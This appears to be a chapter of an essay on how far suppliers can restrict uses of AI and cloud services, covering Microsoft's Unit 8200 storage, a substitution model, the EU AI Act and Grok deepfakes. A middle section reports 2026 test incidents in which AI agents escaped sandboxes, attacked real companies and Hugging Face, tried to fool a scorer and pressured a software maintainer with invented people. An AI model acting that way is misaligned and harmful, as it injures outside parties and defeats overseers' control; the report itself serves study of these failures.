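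Google's withdrawal did not end Maven, though it may have slowed it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) refers to "Palantir's Maven", a system in use in the war against Iran that turns large datasets into operational decisions. Palantir, the company that carried Claude onto classified networks, is therefore the most visible successor to Google. The reference doesn't establish that Palantir took over the same image analysis that Google gave up, or how long the Pentagon had to wait for it.

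### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israel-based outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

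According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200 could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of people it called suspects. Azure let it store the calls of millions, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

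After two reviews of its work for the Israeli military, which included interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) had already said in May that it had no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own machines, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. But the recordings the Guardian described were on Microsoft's own servers.

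Microsoft could not fully see how the ministry used its services, partly because of its own privacy commitments. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had not opened the ministry's files, out of respect for customers' privacy. Investigators instead examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its commitments to customers.

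The promise is valuable because a hospital would hardly trust a cloud company that read its patients' records. It also means Microsoft can see that a customer has stored thousands of terabytes but not whether they contain phone calls or satellite images.

Some employees may have known more. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew that the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest. Microsoft said it had never been aware of the surveillance. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the subsidiary's head had left after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. If they hadn't, better monitoring software would have solved only part of the problem.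 Microsoft has since given employees an anonymous channel for reporting such concerns.

### Where the recordings went

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which The National (2026) covered in June 2026, confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

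The unit had probably moved the recordings by the time Microsoft acted. The Guardian's follow-up, published in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes and reported that the unit appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. Copying that much data at 100 gigabits per second takes about a week. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, and Microsoft's final summary only repeats the public reporting about a planned transfer.

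*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed up the data and that the cut-off had not harmed operations. The officials had an obvious reason to play down any harm. Analysts cited by Israel Hayom (2025) thought that changing providers would take time and technical effort and might temporarily make intelligence analysis less efficient, but was unlikely to paralyse it. Their view seems more plausible, because Azure also provided real-time processing and pattern recognition, which are harder to move than files.

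### A simple model of substitution

Suppose a customer wants a service that N companies could supply, and each independently agrees with probability p. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p = 0.1, each company is very likely to refuse, but the customer still has about a 41% chance of finding a supplier among five companies and an 88% chance among twenty.

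In the same model, a refusal by a company that would otherwise have supplied the service prevents the use only if the other N − 1 companies also refuse, which has probability (1 − p)^(N − 1).

| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one supplies, p = 0.1 | Chance that at least one supplies, p = 0.05 | Chance that one willing supplier's refusal prevents the use, p = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
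| 2 | 19% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 14% |

In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, which they called the "unilateralist's curse". In their model, each member of a group can take an action alone. All want to do good, but each estimates the action's value with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore goes ahead if just one member mistakes it for a beneficial one. For example, if the errors follow a normal distribution and the true harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly acting, and the chance that at least one member of a group of five does so is 58%. If the harm is twice as large, these chances fall to about 2% and 11%.

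The substitution model uses the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, where p comes from honest mistakes and members can reduce it by sharing what they know or deferring to the group's judgment. But in the substitution model, p can also reflect a company's interests and values. A cloud company might know exactly what an intelligence agency intends to store and still want the contract, so talking more with its competitors might not change its mind.

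The substitution model also doesn't assume that the use is harmful. If the Unit 8200 sources who say the project saved lives are right, a customer's ability to find another supplier protects against one company's mistaken moral objections.

### Suppliers influence one another

The model's main weakness is that it assumes each company's decision is independent of the others'. When one company refuses, the customer still has money to spend, which makes the contract more attractive to the next company. Suppose a customer approaches five companies in turn, and the chance of agreement starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points after each refusal. The chance that at least one company agrees is then 85%, compared with 41% if each company's chance stays at 10%.

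Microsoft gave up substantial revenue when it withdrew. Its internal documents from 2023 had estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Globes reported estimates that, by May 2026, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Google, which had withdrawn from Maven, was therefore one of the suppliers replacing Microsoft. The cut-off may have accelerated the move, but it was not the only cause. Amazon and Google had won Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract, in 2021, and Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* describes a wider movement of ministries from Microsoft to the two companies.

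One company's agreement can also make the next company more willing to agree. Nolan notes that when Google employees protested against the 2026 Pentagon deal, the company could answer that its competitors had accepted the same terms and that refusing carried legal and business risks. Anthropic's exclusion had just shown how large those risks were.

Other pressures lower p for every supplier at once, which can reduce the chance that somebody supplies by more than one company's withdrawal does. With five suppliers and p = 0.1, that chance falls from 41% to 34% if one company is certain to refuse. It falls to 23% if p is halved for all five.

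Staff protests have sometimes had this effect, but not reliably. The Maven protest made Google wary of defence work for some years. In 2026 nearly 600 employees, and later around a thousand, signed a letter against the Pentagon deal, but management did not give way. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists they used for organising.

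Pressure also varies between companies. Employees, investors and human rights groups pressed Microsoft hard. Globes considers it the most exposed of the three big cloud companies because it had no special agreement with the Israeli government and held some of the military's data in Europe. If campaigners can influence only one of the three suppliers, their success may mainly move the work to the other two.

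Israel had prepared for that possibility. According to leaked documents described in a report republished by The Wire, the Nimbus contract prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use violates their terms of service, and imposes heavy financial penalties if they do. Google told The Intercept (2024) that its ordinary terms and usage policy govern the contract, but documents the outlet obtained refer to separate "Adjusted Terms of Service", which Israel's finance ministry refused to release. If the leaked account is right, p for these two companies is close to 1 while the contract lasts, and their employees' or executives' views of a particular use make little difference.

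Law could in principle restrict all the suppliers at once, but a customer as determined as Israel will look for suppliers and locations that the law does not cover. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on similar legislation. Under Nimbus, Amazon and Google promised data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre relays the Guardian's report that Israel asked both companies to use a secret code, the "winking mechanism", because it feared that foreign authorities might obtain its data.

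### Worse, slower or dearer substitutes

In the model, any supply is a success for the customer, but a substitute may be slower, more expensive or less capable. A company that withdraws can therefore put the customer at a disadvantage without preventing the use. The analysts' forecast of a temporary loss of efficiency in the Microsoft case is some evidence of this, though nobody has published a measurement of the loss. There is even less evidence for Maven, where Google chose to complete its contract, which gave the Pentagon time to avoid a gap.

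The customer may also be able to supply itself. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers and processors would have cost Unit 8200 significantly less than moving its data to Azure. Others said the collection was too large for the military's own servers, so building enough capacity would probably have taken years. A customer that needs an AI model can become independent more quickly by downloading an open-weight one. Berger expects that if technology companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may stop relying on them, which would leave fewer companies able to refuse anything.

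The timing of a refusal also matters. Microsoft had the most influence in late 2021, before Unit 8200 had built anything on Azure. A refusal then might have sent the unit to a competitor, but it might also have kept the project small for some time. By September 2025 the unit had the recordings and several years' experience working with them. Microsoft now plans stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, when a refusal can have the most effect. However, the reviewers will have to predict what a customer will do, and Microsoft says its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity.

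## AI agents that left their permitted scope in 2026

In the cases so far, a person, sometimes a leaker or a smuggler, decided where each model or chip would go. Dally's claim about containment is that an AI stays where people put it and affects only what they connect to it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the UK government's testing institute, each found that agents they were testing had acted on other people's computers without permission.

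### From answers to actions

Dally's example was a system that only answers questions. An agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction for a tool, such as a command or a web request, and a program carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next instruction. An agent can repeat this thousands of times before anyone reads the record.

An agent with internet access can open accounts, publish files and write to strangers. An agent connected only to an internal server can still reach the internet if that server has internet access and passes on requests. An engineer who listed the agent's direct connections would count only the server. "What it is connected to" can therefore mean either the connections somebody set up or everything the agent can reach through them.

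Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that is supposed to keep the second list as short as the first.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent had to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another, but they could install software through an internal package store, which fetched it from outside.

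Some agents found flaws in the package store that let them reach the internet, and many used the store to exchange messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

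METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents had found a shortcut to the flags, but they wrote in their messages that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and took part anyway.

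Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. They connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after an agent first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

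Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that there were earlier warnings. Agents first used the package store to reach the internet by 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from a cyber test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the crash did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

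OpenAI could have stopped these agents at any time because they ran on its own machines, and it had records of what they were doing. It had most of what it needed for visibility and refusal, but the people who could have ordered a halt did not have all the relevant information.

The research model that caused most of the damage was never meant for release. No customer had access to it, so a rule about which applications may use AI would not have prevented the attack.

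The investigation also shows how engineers can train a behaviour without intending to. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website did not let it set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Training strengthens whatever earns rewards, and OpenAI found that agents probed systems beyond their task more often as one training run went on. The engineers did not know they were training this behaviour, so Dally's premise that an AI does only what its engineers train it to do is true of this agent only in the sense that its training rewarded what it did.

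METR's findings are limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that it calls often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. The account may be incomplete, but what it does include is probably accurate because it embarrasses OpenAI.

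### Real companies inside Anthropic's simulations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied fictional networks for Claude to attack. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

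In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

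The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified them all on 24 July. By the end of the month it had reached two victims, neither of which had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that everything it encountered was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in a later assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

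The main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the network was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily. It stopped only when the evidence that the network was real was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued the attack in most reruns, which made its original decision less reassuring. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

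### AISI's tests

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, to compare the networks as tests of hacking skill. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models, the instructions listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and some systems that they were not, but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the open internet.

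AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves because the runs were not independent. A single Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the activity, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

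The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the network, and ended every run within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. Programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and missing filters. AISI admits that it accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

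AISI later ran a study that also simulated the outside world. On 28 September AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web reported that a pre-release Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Astra's cyber filters were off for this study too.

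However, OpenAI claims in Astra's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time in one of OpenAI's tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's results and the earlier findings may both be correct, because a model can learn to respect limits in the kinds of situation its developer tests and still ignore them in others.

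Simulated tests are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on a real network, or they might make the same statement there, as Mythos 5 did.

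### What the missing safeguards mean for ordinary use

In all of these tests, as in the government tests of Kimi K3, the testers left off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to public models so that they could measure full ability. OpenAI's agents also ran without the standing instructions to stay within bounds that its commercial agents receive, and without "auto-review", a feature in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

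These safeguards probably make a large difference. In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software of Codex, its programming product, and attacks on systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the company's three main incidents. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

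But the companies tested their safeguards against incidents they had already studied, and a new kind of incident might get past them. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The safeguards are also least likely to be running when a developer is testing its newest model, before anyone knows what that model can do.

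These safeguards also do not protect against someone who runs an open-weight model without them. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Bad configuration or unknown connections

One interpretation is that people made ordinary mistakes. Anthropic mistakenly thought its machines were offline, and it writes that its incidents would not have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended. AISI deliberately allowed internet access but did not monitor it closely enough. On this view, Dally's premise that an AI can affect only what it can reach is still useful to engineers, because it implies that developers should restrict what an AI can reach and check that the barriers work. After the attack, OpenAI restricted its agents' access by removing the package store from its research environment and, at first, blocking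 all outgoing connections from the agents' workloads.

The other interpretation is that the makers never fully controlled what their systems were connected to, because they did not know about every connection. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct internet access, which it now says "proved insufficient". The agents got out through another connection, flaws in the package store that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer had known about. People can also connect an agent to the outside world, as AISI discovered when an agent wrote to a software maintainer.

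Mistakes are a good explanation for what happened with Anthropic's and AISI's networks. A simple check could have found Anthropic's open connection, and AISI knew about its own. Mistakes explain OpenAI's case less well, though OpenAI also made avoidable ones, such as giving many agents the same credential and resuming the tests within days of a compromise.

Dally's premise is therefore less reassuring when the agent is more skilled. A weak agent can use only the connections that engineers built for it, so a list of those connections is a good guide to what it can affect. An agent that finds unknown flaws can also use connections that nobody has listed. The premise remains true, but people may learn of a connection only after the agent has used it.

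Running more agents also makes it more likely that at least one will leave its permitted scope. If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% for 100 runs but 95% for 30,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. The agents also shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

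Better engineering can reduce this risk considerably. OpenAI now plans several independent barriers. If an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of three such barriers, it has a 1 in a million chance of getting past all three. Barriers that share a weakness give much less protection. OpenAI's package store was such a weakness because agents in many separate sandboxes could reach it.

### The incentive to connect

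If safety depends on connecting AI to fewer systems, it also depends on whether developers are willing to do that. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argued that people will have strong economic reasons to give AI systems more to do. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that developers will connect AI to everything because doing so is profitable.

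A travel assistant that can only suggest flights is worth less to customers than one that can search, book and pay. A developer that adds these connections takes business from those that do not, so the others follow, without anyone having to decide that AI should be connected to everything. Human approval then becomes the bottleneck. If an agent takes 2,000 actions on a task and a person spends 30 seconds approving each, the approvals take almost 17 hours. Customers will be tempted to approve everything in advance, which removes the human Dally wanted between the output and any grave harm.

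Organizations connect agents to other systems for safety testing as well as for profit. OpenAI and AISI were both trying to find out how dangerous the models were. OpenAI's agents had access to the package store because they could not do much useful work without software, and AISI allowed internet access to make its test realistic. Commercial developers are also extending agents into the physical world. Anthropic is previewing a shared specification that lets agents operate physical devices, for research laboratories and manufacturers. Anthropic intends the standard to make this safer, and it may well do so, but it also makes it easier to connect more devices.

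The developers' response to the incidents is the best evidence against this argument. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and delayed other large training runs. Axios reported that OpenAI took a two-week break in August from the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox again and that the company was pausing once more.

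These pauses cost developers money and delay them in a race where a lead may last only months, so developers do not simply follow the incentive to connect their agents. The Hugging Face attack was one cause, but OpenAI also had a separate reason for caution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the forthcoming Astra. It later released Astra but reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for selected users. The August pause delayed the sale of connected agents, but the reasons to sell them did not change.

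OpenAI's decision about the next version is stronger evidence of developer control. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI withheld the model because of the same fault that had caused the summer's incidents. It could do so because it had tested for that fault and had not yet released the weights. A competitor that reaches the same capability a few months later will have to run its own test, and may have more to gain from releasing its model if OpenAI is still withholding its own.

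## The EU AI Act: legal duties tied to intended purpose

Legislators can make a limit compulsory for everyone in a market, so that a decision like OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra is no longer left to individual companies. The best-known attempt to do this is the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Much of it regulates the use of AI rather than the creation of models, as Dally had recommended.

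### What a provider says its system is for

The Act places most duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. People who use a system only for personal, non-professional activity are not "deployers" under the Act.

The legal duties that apply to an AI system depend largely on its "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. That use is the one stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so a regulator can establish the purpose by reading them. For example, if a company advertises its chatbot as a way to screen job candidates, then screening candidates is an intended purpose of the chatbot.

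"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a doctor misuses tumour-detection software by relying on it for a type of scan it was not built for, but the company that sells it should expect this to happen. Providers of high-risk systems must assess such misuse in advance.

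These definitions are easier to apply to the scan software than to a chatbot, whose users choose the task. The think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) notes that the purpose and risk category of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to determine.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the original list covers manipulative, exploitative, and social control or surveillance practices that violate fundamental rights. For example, companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety uses, and the use of profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Hartzog had asked the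 senators for broader bans on both emotion recognition and crime prediction.

High-risk uses are legal but carry extra duties. Annex III lists them by field: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need outside inspection under other EU laws, such as some medical devices.

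### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This might happen to a delivery company that pays for a general chatbot to help staff draft letters, if its personnel department then sets the chatbot up to score and shortlist job applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one also becomes its provider.

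| | Drafting letters | Ranking applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot's developer | Documents its model and makes sure people know they are dealing with AI | Keeps its duties for the model, but is no longer the provider of this particular system |
| The delivery company | Helps its staff learn to use AI competently | As provider: manages risks, writes technical documentation, designs for human oversight, assesses whether the system complies, and registers it. As deployer: supervises its use and tells applicants about it |

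According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which incorporates the amendments of July 2026, the developer must also give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, an explanation of the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and targeted access for testing. For the delivery company, the most useful information might be that the model scores otherwise identical CVs differently when the name changes.

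Small differences in the task can change its legal status. The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples, which come from draft guidelines according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. If an applicant asks an AI system to tailor her CV to a vacancy, the use is not high-risk. If the employer uses the system to put the information from her CV into a searchable database, the use is exempt as a narrow task that doesn't materially affect selection. A tool that ranks her against other applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter can override the ranking. A model could read the same CV in all three cases, and the requests might differ by only a sentence.

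Developers can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* considers a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company does so anyway. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company could become a high-risk provider without realising it.

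In that case, the employer would have to explain to regulators a system it did not build, and Article 25 would not require Microsoft to help. There is a good argument for this: it would be odd to make a developer assist with a use it had prohibited, and an employer that cannot meet the duties ought to stop using the system. But the developer gains this exemption by writing the prohibition, whether or not it checks that customers obey it.

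### Prescribing beyond the label

American drug law also relies on a maker's stated purposes. The Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for the conditions listed on its label and restricts the company from promoting it for others. Doctors may still prescribe it for other conditions, which is called off-label prescribing. David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001 was off-label, and found little or no scientific support for 73% of that use.

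The 21% figure shows that a maker's stated purpose can be a poor guide to how a product is used, even when only licensed professionals can prescribe it. A personnel manager needs no licence to give a chatbot a new task, and can probably find one more easily than a doctor can find a new use for a heart drug. Off-label prescribing is legal, so the figure does not measure how often people break rules.

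As written, the AI Act is stricter than drug law about users who change a product's purpose. A doctor who prescribes off-label remains responsible for the patient's care but does not take on the manufacturer's duties. The delivery company would take on the provider's duties because its new use is high-risk. Using the chatbot to plan a staff party would not have made the company take on those duties.

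### Rules for models that have no single purpose

The Act's first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Such rules were added after generative AI spread rapidly, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A law that covered only finished systems would therefore have missed the developers who know most about the models inside them. It would also have left a company like the delivery firm with duties it could not meet without information from the model's developer.

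Developers of general-purpose models must now document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks such as those to public health and security. These duties do not depend on how any particular customer uses the model.

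A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. It still has to meet the copyright and training-summary duties, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that uses such a model to rank job applicants gets no exemption for the resulting high-risk system.

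Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself does not settle who is responsible for a model after somebody modifies it. Under the Commission's guidance, somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. This threshold spares small companies that adapt a model to their own documents, but it is a poor measure of danger. Glarou and Jaggi restored a model's suppressed medical knowledge by retraining it with less than 1/3,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

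The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European army from using AI for lethal autonomous warfare, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon. It would still apply if a police force used the same model for ordinary law enforcement.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). As worded, that exclusion covers much of the work on the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

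### What applies now

The Act takes effect in stages. In July 2026 legislators amended it and postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply that August. The dates below come mainly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
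| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the bans and of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and late appointments of national regulators as reasons for the postponement. The postponement covers Article 25, so until December 2027 the delivery company can rank applicants without taking on the provider's duties, although laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to it.

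A vendor that lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the duties until the vendor significantly changes the tool's design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early. If regulators treat a new version of the underlying model as a significant change, the exemption may not last long for a tool built on a hosted chatbot.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers over the developers of the most advanced models. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission document, lists requests for information, access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risks, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall could not retrieve published weights. The AI Office, the part of the Commission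 that supervises these developers, says it prefers to try technical discussion before using its formal powers.

### Grok and the ban on undressing people

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained an image-editing button on X, his social network. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP, describes complaints that some users had Grok remove people's clothes from their photographs without consent. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that people made at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images with Grok and spread them on X, linking to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. On 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet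 weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still making sexualised images of prominent women and of minors.

Musk's companies were well placed to prevent this because they ran both the chatbot and the network. They may not have wanted these images, but they offered the function without reliable safeguards against them. Governments wanted tighter limits on Grok than the developer had set, whereas in the Pentagon dispute the developer was the one seeking tighter limits. The applications "we allow" included one that much of the public found abhorrent.

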